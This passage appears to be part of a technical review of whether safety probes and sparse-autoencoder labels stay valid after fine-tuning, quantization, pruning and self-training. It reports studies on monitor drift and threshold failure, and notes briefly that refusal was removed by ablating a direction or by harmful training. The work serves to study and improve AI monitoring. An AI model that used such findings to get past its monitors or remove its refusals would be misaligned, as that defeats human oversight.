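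These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because they pool all twelve updates, and only 16 of the 840 quantization cells had a big drop. After fine-tuning alone, the personal-data probes must therefore have had a big drop in at least 82% of cells, and their AUC fell below 0.70 in 43%.

Part of the difference between monitors comes from their starting AUCs, because AUC is compressed near 1. Converting AUC to d, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, gives a fairer comparison, using the formula AUC = Φ(d/√2). A probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its d before its AUC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The median losses in d were roughly 31% for personal data, 12% for both harmfulness and high stakes, and 8% for refusal. Personal-data probes were still the most fragile, but their loss was about 4 times that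 of refusal probes, compared with 17 times when measured in raw AUC.

The privacy adapters can't have contributed much to the big drops in the personal-data cells, although Duan suggests they contributed by retraining what the probes detect. The privacy adapter and its merged version account for 120 of the 420 personal-data cells after fine-tuning. Even if all 120 had a big drop, at least 224 of the other 300 did too.

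Duan also suggests that personal data is a narrow property of the text, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure the variance along any probe's direction. The choice of token may also matter. A name or phone number can occur anywhere in a prompt, and a probe at the last token can detect it only if the model has carried the information to that token. There is little reason for a model to do this reliably, and fine-tuning could easily change how it does so. Probes that classify each token, like Goodfire's, would not depend on this, but Duan did not test any.

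The recall figures better reflect what a developer would notice. Recall is the share of positives that a monitor flags, and developers usually want it at a low false-positive rate because most traffic is harmless. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 11.7 percentage points of recall, although their AUC fell by only 0.014. The personal-data probes lost 6.7 points, probably because their recall was already low. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUC of 0.848 catches only about 19% of positives at that rate. These figures are also noisy, because a test set had at most about 150 negatives and a 1% rate therefore allows only one false alarm.

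Duan concluded from the stability of the refusal probes that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily make its monitor stale. But the labels in XSTest describe the prompts, not the model's responses, so they stay the same even if safety training makes the model refuse more often. A monitor that predicts whether the model is about to refuse would be a harder test. The result may not be general even for XSTest, since *Relative Representations* reports losses of 0.05 to 0.10 on the same prompts after refusal training, with similar losses for LoRA and QLoRA.

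The high-stakes monitor is the least realistic of the four because its prompts come from templates. Leaving it out makes the contrast slightly stronger, with big drops in 2.5% of cells after quantization, 48% after LoRA and 59% after QLoRA.

### Whether the information moved or disappeared

To find out how often the information survives when a frozen probe fails, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost AUC they recovered. For example, if an update lowers a frozen probe's AUC from 0.85 to 0.71 and a new probe reaches 0.847, the new probe has recovered 98% of the loss. The median recovery was 98.1%, so in most of these cells a linear probe could still read the information. Duan also found that a correction fitted without labels made the old probes work again.

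*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) has similar evidence from a larger model. It compares probes for truth trained separately on successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model that comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model) made truth easier to read, and probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model with any number of training labels.

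The median can hide exceptions like the one in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, and 42 cells is a small sample of the 768 that had a big drop.

Duan also checked whether the damage was limited to probes that read the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost more AUC (0.082) than probes that read the prompt (0.030). Twelve cells are too few to show that response monitors are generally more fragile, but the result suggests that reading the response does not avoid the problem.

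### Predicting which monitors will fail

If developers could predict which monitors an update will damage, they could test those first. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from what a developer knows before running the updated model: the kind of update and its purpose, the monitor, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and measurements of the old activations, such as the distance between the centres of the two classes.

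A developer could predict much of this without a statistical model by looking up the average change in past cells with the same update, layer and monitor. Duan therefore compared the predictors with eight such lookup tables in four tests. Each test left some data out of training and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The target, set in advance, was to beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two or more tests.

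| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictors met the target but missed the margin when they had to rank cells for a model they had not seen. A developer that adopts a new model is in the same position. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictors could learn from only one before being tested on the other. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well they would do with more models to learn from.

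The gains in the other tests may be inflated. When Duan left out merged LoRA, the training data still contained ordinary LoRA, which had almost identical results. A lookup table can't use this similarity because the two updates have different names, but a predictor that is given each adapter's purpose can. Duan also compares the best of 16 combinations of predictor and inputs with the best of eight tables, and the margin for an unseen monitor, 0.053, is small enough that this selection could explain it.

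The ranking seems useful for deciding what to retest first. A developer with time to retest 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops with the ranking than with the alternatives Duan considered. But retesting a probe takes only one pass of stored, labelled prompts through the new model, so a developer with a few monitors can test them all.

### Updates that left AUC almost unchanged

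Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested larger models and heavier training and got a much more favourable result. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. Each has two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it unchanged to both successors. The probe was always tested on types of prompt left out of its training.

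The probes' AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. If the activations for each class formed a round cloud and nothing else had changed, a 30° turn would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept more of their separation than expected from the angles, perhaps because part of the rotation was into directions that the probe ignores. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC, so measuring rotation cannot replace testing the probe.

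The probes responded partly to alarming language. On XSTest, where both classes contain such language, they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on OR-Bench the margin fell to as little as 0.03. Some of the performance they kept after the update may therefore have come from responding to wording rather than to harm.

This result conflicts with Duan's less than it seems to, because both used XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes had a big drop in at most 12% of cells after fine-tuning. The results on harmfulness conflict more clearly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested frozen harm probes on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets for some updates, for 18 cases in all. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006, so none was stale by Duan's definitions. In ten of the 18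 cases, AUC changed by at most 0.004 on WildGuardMix, where Duan's probes had a big drop in at least half of the cells after fine-tuning.

 In the one other case on that dataset, the AUC rose by 0.005.

The two studies built their probes differently. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, compared with Duan's 600 or so, averaged the activations over many tokens, and chose the best layer for each model. These choices seem to affect how much the AUC falls. It fell by up to 0.106 at other layers, and by up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large probe weights. One update that had left the AUC almost unchanged lowered it by 0.048 when the probe read only the last token, but the layer and the penalty also changed in that test. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B and found a median drop in AUC of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They do not explain the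 difference.

These public updates involved heavier training than Duan's small adapters but evidently did no more damage. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, the monitors' false-positive rates were further from their target after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a short fine-tune may still disturb a monitor considerably.

The effect of reinforcement learning on frozen probes remains largely untested. Tsatsos looked at some models trained this way but left them out because their activations had barely moved from the base model's. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Fighting the Drift*, that followed frozen probes through supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages and found that most of the loss came after the supervised stage. None of these studies tested a frozen probe after an update to a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

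### Thresholds that fail while AUC holds

A monitor in use has a fixed threshold, and Duan's measurements don't show how it performs after an update. Shire and Kim set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then counted how many it flagged on the new one. When Mistral-7B became a chat model, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases. It fell by more than half in one case, the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, but the share of harmful prompts flagged also dropped, from 74% to 37%. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks made little difference.

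Nine of the ten increases occurred when the old version was a base model. Of the eight updates to models that had already had some post-training, the rate stayed within a factor of two in six. The comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of prompt format, because most of the base-model tests used raw text prompts, while the chat models received prompts in their usual chat format. It therefore doesn't establish that developers would do better to train monitors on chat models.

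The false-positive rate changes mostly because all the scores shift together, as the theory describes. Shire and Kim set aside 63 cases to test this. In 90% of them, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean alone did so in 73%.

The LoRA runs show that the direction of the shift matters. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it was 1.6 times the target. Safety training moved the activations of harmless prompts further, and in a direction closer to the probe's, towards the harmful side. The angle between the shift and the probe's direction was still close to 90°, but a small movement along the probe's direction is enough to push many harmless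 prompts over a threshold set to flag 1% of them.

Deliberately harmful training has a similar effect. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that after such training had removed a model's refusals, frozen probes could usually still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but with their old thresholds they often classified prompts little better than chance.

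Testing AUC after each update would miss most of these failures. In tests across many layers, a rule based on Duan's criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim's alternative passes a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores. It flagged 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. It would not detect a monitor that has stopped recognising harmful prompts but still scores harmless ones the same. Testing for that requires labelled harmful prompts.

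## Before-and-after tests of sparse autoencoders

Labelled prompts are enough to show whether a probe still works after an update, because a probe gives only one score. An SAE has thousands of latents, and it can still reconstruct activations accurately after an update even if individual latents become active on different text. Most tests of frozen SAEs measure reconstruction, which usually gets only slightly worse when a base model is fine-tuned into a chat model. Tests of single latents find larger changes, so latent labels written for the old model are less dependable than one would expect from the reconstruction error.

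### From base model to chat model

In 2024, researchers tested whether an SAE trained on a base model would also work on its chat version. They used three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each, they trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, both at a middle layer of the residual stream, and then swapped them. They also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue from there, and measured how much its loss rose. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a rise means worse predictions. For Mistral-7B, the results on ordinary text were:

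| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |

The base SAE did almost as little harm to the chat model's predictions as the chat model's own SAE. On a commonly used scale where 100% is the unaltered model and 0% is a model with the layer's activations set to zero, the base SAE scored 98.85% and the chat SAE 99.01%. The difference looks very small on this scale because setting the activations to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 100%. The variance explained shows a clearer gap. The base SAE also had a third more latents active per token on the chat model than on the base model, an early sign that labels might not carry over.

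Qwen gave similar results, but the SAEs for Gemma 2B did not transfer, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions differ more than usual.

The figures in the table also exclude some extremely long activation vectors, which make up fewer than 1% of activations and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. The base SAE reconstructed these so badly in Mistral's chat model that including them lowers the variance explained from 60.9% to 32.2%. Fine-tuning the SAE on 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train it originally, raised the variance explained to 65.4% with all activations included.

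A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same difference between Gemma and Mistral after more specialised training. An SAE for Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, while one for Gemma 2B got much worse on a version fine-tuned to write Python. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. However, the Python model's developer started from Gemma's chat version, on which the base SAE already failed, so the Python training may not be the cause. Some individual latents in the Gemma SAE still seemed to transfer, though the SAE as a whole did not.

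### Old latents, active on different text

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on the base versions at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at a time, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

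Galichin and colleagues then changed the text and the model one at a time. When they replaced web text with chat conversations but kept the base model, the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points. Most of the extra error therefore came from the text and would have occurred without any update to the model. The Qwen models showed little change at either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the models' original training data.

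SAEs trained directly on the chat models explained about 9 points more of the variance than SAEs transferred from the base models. Part of this gap comes from the chat SAEs having learned from chat data, so it doesn't measure the staleness penalty alone. The chat SAEs also had only a quarter as much training as the base SAEs, so the gap might be larger with equal training.

The simplest explanation for the successful transfer is that a chat model's activations are nearly the same as its base model's. To see whether this was enough, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text. They kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which was typically 13% to 17% of them, depending on depth. For these tokens they calculated two ratios:

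Explained ratio = (mean squared error between a_chat and â_chat) / (mean squared error between a_chat and a_base)

Intersection ratio = (latents active in both versions) / (latents active in at least one version)

Here a_base and a_chat are the two activations, and â_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of a_chat. An explained ratio below 1 means that â_chat is closer to a_chat than a_base is. This ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAE could reconstruct activations that had changed considerably. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each version, the two versions share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5.

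Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly keeps the model's existing directions but changes when the model uses them. The direction still works, but its label may no longer be accurate. This differs from cases where a probe fails because its feature has moved to a new direction.

For example, a latent labelled "descriptions of violence" in the base model might also activate in the chat model when a user asks how to pick a lock. As with the "personal data" label in the first section, the reconstruction error would not reveal this. To correct the label, researchers would have to find the passages that activate the latent most strongly in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues did not do this, so their results do not show how many labels would need to change.

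The two ratios are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers kept only tokens with a cosine below 0.9, which ensured that the denominator of the explained ratio was large. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times their squared length. Any SAE whose squared error is less than a fifth of the activation's squared length would therefore score below 1 on these tokens.

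The intersection ratio needs a baseline, such as its value after a small random disturbance. A tiny change can make the 100th and 101st strongest latents swap places, and the ratio counts that swap as heavily as losing the strongest latent. The ratio is also measured only on the tokens that changed most, so the overlap on the rest is probably higher.

### Refusal as a test of feature drift

Galichin and colleagues tested their account on refusal, which chat models learn in fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin's team computed this direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They averaged the model's activations just before it starts to respond, separately for harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

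Next, they measured how much more active each latent of the base SAE was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this separately for the base and chat models and took the top 64 latents from each. Only five latents were on both lists. A researcher who used the base model to find latents for harmful requests would therefore have missed 59 of the chat model's top 64.

To test whether these latents affect refusal, the researchers combined the decoder directions of each set of 64 into one vector, choosing weights that matched it as closely as possible to the refusal direction. They removed each vector from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful prompts and, in a separate test, added it on 100 harmless ones.

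| Latents chosen using | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any intervention, all or nearly all of the chat model's responses to the harmful prompts were safe. Removing the vector built from the chat model's latents reduced safe responses as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Removing a vector built from the base model's latents by the same fitting procedure had much less effect, so the fitting alone can't explain the result.

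A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, since a combination of 64 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically reach 0.17 at most. But the combined vector accounts for only 0.51², or 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. Chat training might have created the rest, or it might already have been in the base model and the SAE failed to capture it. The experiment therefore shows that existing latents play a part in refusal, but it doesn't rule out new features.

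The change in weights also doesn't fully explain the small overlap between the two lists. The chat model received each instruction in its chat format, while the base model received plain text followed by a line break. The researchers read the activations at the last token before the response, which was part of this formatting, so different latents might have been active there even with identical weights. Giving both models the same format would have separated the two effects.

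### Narrow fine-tuning and LoRA

Changes much smaller than turning a model into a chat model can also affect which latents are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, which already followed instructions. Chopra trained three copies on 2,000 examples each, with one copy learning logical inference, one school mathematics and one refusing harmful requests. The fourth copy trained on only 50 examples of calling software tools. Chopra then ran held-out examples from each task through the original and fine-tuned models and compared the activations and the latents of a frozen SAE.

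| Task | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Latent cosine, layer 7 | Latent cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations kept a cosine of at least 0.96 throughout, while the latents diverged much more, especially at layer 22 of 26. One possible reason is that activations contain a large part that is the same for all text. Suppose each activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 3 and a perpendicular, text-dependent vector of length 1. If an update turns the text-dependent vector by 53°, its cosine with its old direction is 0.6, but the cosine between the whole activations before and after the update is still (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. An SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, so its latents mainly reflect the part that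 turned.

Chopra did not measure how large the shared part is in Gemma, so this is only a possible explanation. Thresholds may also contribute, because a latent just above its threshold can switch off completely after a slight change. In either case, a high cosine between raw activations is poor evidence that old labels still apply. Similar changes could have occurred in Mistral's mathematics model despite its cosine of 0.965.

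Chopra also looked for the latents that fine-tuning had disturbed most. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, added each one to the old activations, and recorded which latents switched on or off. The labels of these latents partly matched the tasks, but every task also disturbed some latents whose labels had no apparent connection to it. Those disturbances might be side effects of the training, or the labels might have been too narrow from the start. Chopra used the labels published for the original model and did not check them against the fine-tuned copies.

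The evidence on LoRA is weaker. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, with ranks from 4 to 32, then subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and passed only the differences through an SAE for the base model. The reconstruction error was larger than the difference vector at every layer and rank, so an SAE that always returned zero would have done better. New SAEs trained on the differences had 46% to 86% less error. Prasanth K concludes that tools made for a base model may fail to detect what an adapter adds.

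This conclusion doesn't follow from the test, because the test gave the frozen SAE differences between activations, while an SAE in use takes whole activations. An SAE is trained to reconstruct whole activations, and it adds a fixed vector to every reconstruction. That vector can easily be longer than a short difference vector, which would make the reconstruction error large. The results fit this explanation, since the error was worst at layer 5, where the differences were shortest. A fairer test would pass the base and adapted activations through the SAE separately and compare the two sets of latents.

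Prasanth K also reports that the new SAEs' directions had little in common with those in the old dictionary. The median cosine between a new direction and its closest match among the 16,384 old ones was 0.066. The best of 16,384 random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would also have a cosine of about 0.066, so the new directions matched the old ones no better than chance. The study instead compares 0.066 with about zero, which is the expected value for a single random pair. The poor match could mean that the adapters use new directions, but it would also happen if many of the new latents had barely moved from their random starting points during training.

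Prasanth K acknowledges that the adapters did not change the model's answers to test prompts either. Frozen probes often lose accuracy after LoRA, so SAEs may well be affected too, but showing this would require adapters that change the model's behavior.

### Five updates in a row

Developers often update a model several times, and small changes can add up. Gupte and colleagues followed frozen SAEs through five rounds of training in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each round, the model trained on about 5 million tokens of text generated by its predecessor. Training a model on its own output is known to make it worse. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of a control model trained for the same number of steps on fresh human text, and Gemma's was 1.46 times that of its control.

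The researchers defined damage as the difference between an SAE's results on the control and on the self-trained model from the same round. In Pythia, damage to a frozen SAE grew over the rounds, in both reconstruction error and the number of active latents. This happened with dictionaries of three sizes and three designs, and the damage was greatest for the largest dictionary. In Gemma, the frozen SAE showed little damage at layer 5, moderate damage at layer 12, and heavy damage at layer 19.

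Fine-tuning the SAE on each new model removed most of the damage to reconstruction, even at Gemma's layer 19. To test whether individual latents had also recovered, Gupte and colleagues used 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the programming language of a piece of code. For each task, they trained a classifier on only the one, two or five latents that best separated the classes, and another on all the latents.

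In Pythia, the classifiers with only a few latents fell further behind the control over the rounds, and fine-tuning the SAE did not fix this. The classifiers that used all the latents stayed close to the control. The information was still in the dictionary but had spread over more latents, as the rotation argument in the theory section suggested might happen. It would be harder to find one latent to label "nurse", even though the SAE's reconstruction seemed good.

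Gemma did not show the same lasting loss. The clearest damage to its small classifiers was at layer 12, and fine-tuning repaired much of it. Gemma may have changed less, because the two models trained at different learning rates and Gemma's weights were stored in bf16, which loses very small updates. Each series of models also used only one random seed. The experiment therefore can't establish that larger models are more robust.

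Gupte and colleagues ran two further tests in which they switched latents off. In the first, spurious correlation removal, a classifier learned to recognise professions from a biased sample, such as one in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied partly on gender. The researchers then switched off the latents most closely tied to gender and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned on a balanced sample. In the second, targeted probe perturbation, they switched off the latents for one class and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. Fine-tuned SAEs still did somewhat worse than the control on the gender test in both models, but the targeted test showed no consistent damage.

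Subtracting the control isolates the effect of self-generated text, but it also removes any staleness that ordinary training causes. Pythia's control also changed (its perplexity rose from 23 to about 30), so a frozen SAE may have become stale there too. The experiment therefore shows that damage can accumulate over several updates, but not how many ordinary updates an SAE can go through before it becomes stale.

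### Quantization

Quantization rarely harmed the frozen probes in the previous section, but it can have a larger effect on latents. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits, then correlated each latent's activity before and after rounding on the same tokens. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. Duan excluded latents active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer.

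| Bits | Survived, Pythia-70M | Survived, Gemma-2-2B | Damaged, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 8 bits, the result agrees with the probe tests. At 4 bits they seem to conflict, since probes lost almost no accuracy with the 4-bit format NF4, while over half of Gemma's latents were damaged. One reason is that Duan used plain rounding, which is cruder than NF4 and the other 4-bit methods developers normally use. The latent test is also stricter, because a latent has to follow its old pattern of activity across hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a probe only has to keep two groups of prompts apart.

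How many latents survive also depends on the correlation cut-off. With Pythia at 6 bits, 80% survive at a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44% at 0.95. A label may still fit a latent with a correlation of 0.85, so the share of labels that remain usable is probably higher than the share of latents counted as surviving.

Duan ranked Gemma's latents by their highest activity in the original model. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. A simple classifier using four such statistics from the original model predicted, with an AUC of 0.97, which latents would survive. A developer could use such a classifier to decide which labels to check first, although Duan tested it only on latents from the same model and with the same kind of rounding.

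Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can hide damage to latents. This holds because perplexity doesn't measure what any latent does, but Duan's example is less convincing. Rounding to 7 bits improved Gemma's perplexity while 18.7% of its latents failed to survive. However, Gemma's perplexity before rounding was 459, or 46 with a method that gives the model more context, and both are very high for such a model. Gupte and colleagues measured 23 for the much smaller Pythia-160M, though on different text. Something in the evaluation probably kept Gemma from working normally, and if so, a slight improvement after rounding means little.

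### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. In the residual stream at Gemma's layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for a new SAE trained on the pruned model, but the original degraded the model's predictions slightly less. The researchers concluded that training a new SAE for each compressed model may be unnecessary.

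The study compared the SAEs only on the pruned model, so it can't show how much worse the original SAE worked after pruning. The new SAE may also have trained poorly, which would make it a poor standard for comparison. In one test at the output of an MLP block, the researchers used each SAE to try to change the country that the model associates with a city without changing its other facts. The original SAE scored 0.55 and the new one scored 0.19.

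A later study by the same group supplies the missing comparison. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested frozen SAEs at every layer of Gemma-2-2B before and after pruning half of the weights. They compared three methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are, and SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. In the middle third of the layers, the averages were:

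| Model | Variance explained | Prediction score | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.876 | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Wanda | 0.851 | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.828 | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.778 | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |

The prediction score compares the model's output with and without the SAE's reconstruction, and 1 means no difference. After pruning with Wanda, this score was unchanged, but the SAE did 21% worse at removing the spurious correlation and 28% worse at targeting a single class. The two pruning studies can both be right, because an old SAE may do as well as a hastily trained replacement and still be less useful than it was before the update.

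The researchers explain the differences between methods by how much pruning disturbs a layer's output. If pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and the layer's inputs x have the second-moment matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ], the expected squared change in the output is

E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

A change in the weights therefore does more harm if it acts on directions in which the inputs are large. Magnitude pruning should do the most damage because it ignores the inputs, and it did. SparseGPT should do the least because it comes closest to minimising this quantity, but Wanda preserved the Gemma-2-2B SAEs better on nearly every measure. So the formula explains why magnitude pruning is worst, but not the order of the other two.

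Pruning and quantization also tend to disturb the same latents. Duan pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, to raise its perplexity by roughly as much as rounding to 6 bits had. Of the latents that failed to survive pruning, quantization or both, 79% survived neither. In Pythia the figure was 86%. This fits the finding about weak latents, which either method easily disturbs. So testing a model under one form of compression might identify many of the labels that another form would put at risk.

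### Which layers change most

In both Chopra's work and the self-training experiment, the largest changes were in late layers, as expected, because changes add up along the residual stream. Galichin and colleagues did not find that SAEs failed at the deepest layers they tested, but those layers were only about three-quarters of the way through each model. They also measured how well the SAE could reconstruct activations rather than how closely each latent kept its old behaviour.

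The 2026 pruning study reports that middle layers are the most vulnerable on average across eight measures and three pruning methods. Not every measure shows this pattern. Magnitude pruning lowered the variance explained slightly more in late layers (13%) than in middle layers (11%), but it reduced the ability to remove a spurious correlation much more in middle layers (57%) than in late ones (18%). The researchers hypothesize that disturbances from the early layers collect in the middle of the model, while late layers depend less on earlier ones because they mostly turn a finished representation into output. Their theory does not yet explain this hypothesized pattern.

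In the self-training experiment, Gemma's early layer was the most stable. In Chopra's tests, the latents changed least at layer 7 for logical inference and refusal, but at layer 13 for mathematics and tool calling. An SAE fitted to an early or middle layer is therefore probably safer to keep after further training than one fitted to a late layer. But researchers often want to study the later layers, where features tend to represent meaning and context more than individual words. They would need to recheck the labels there even if the reconstruction error has barely changed.

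## Why a relearned dictionary is hard to compare with the old one

A new SAE trained on the updated model will fit the new activations, but it won't by itself show what the update changed. Latents come in an arbitrary order, so latent 500 in one SAE has no connection to latent 500 in another. Researchers have to match the new latents to the old ones before they can tell whether a feature survived, moved or vanished. Many latents have no counterpart, even when both SAEs were trained on the same unchanged model.

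### Two dictionaries for the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the same MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

The researchers paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

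Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer words. If the two SAEs had been trained before and after a model update, someone might have concluded that the model had lost a feature for legal citations.

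Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more latents active at a time, and it rose with longer training.

The amount of training data can have a large effect on how many latents match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. By the same strict criterion, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved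 the model's predictions about as well as the reference did.

Two latents can be a poor match even when the encoder and decoder matchings both pair them. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' example pairs, which had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was active on medical topics and the other on mathematical expressions and code. Two of their three published pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the overlap might have been even lower.

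### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

If a latent appears in one SAE but not in a second, we can't tell from those two alone whether it is rarely learned or just happened to be missing from the second. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

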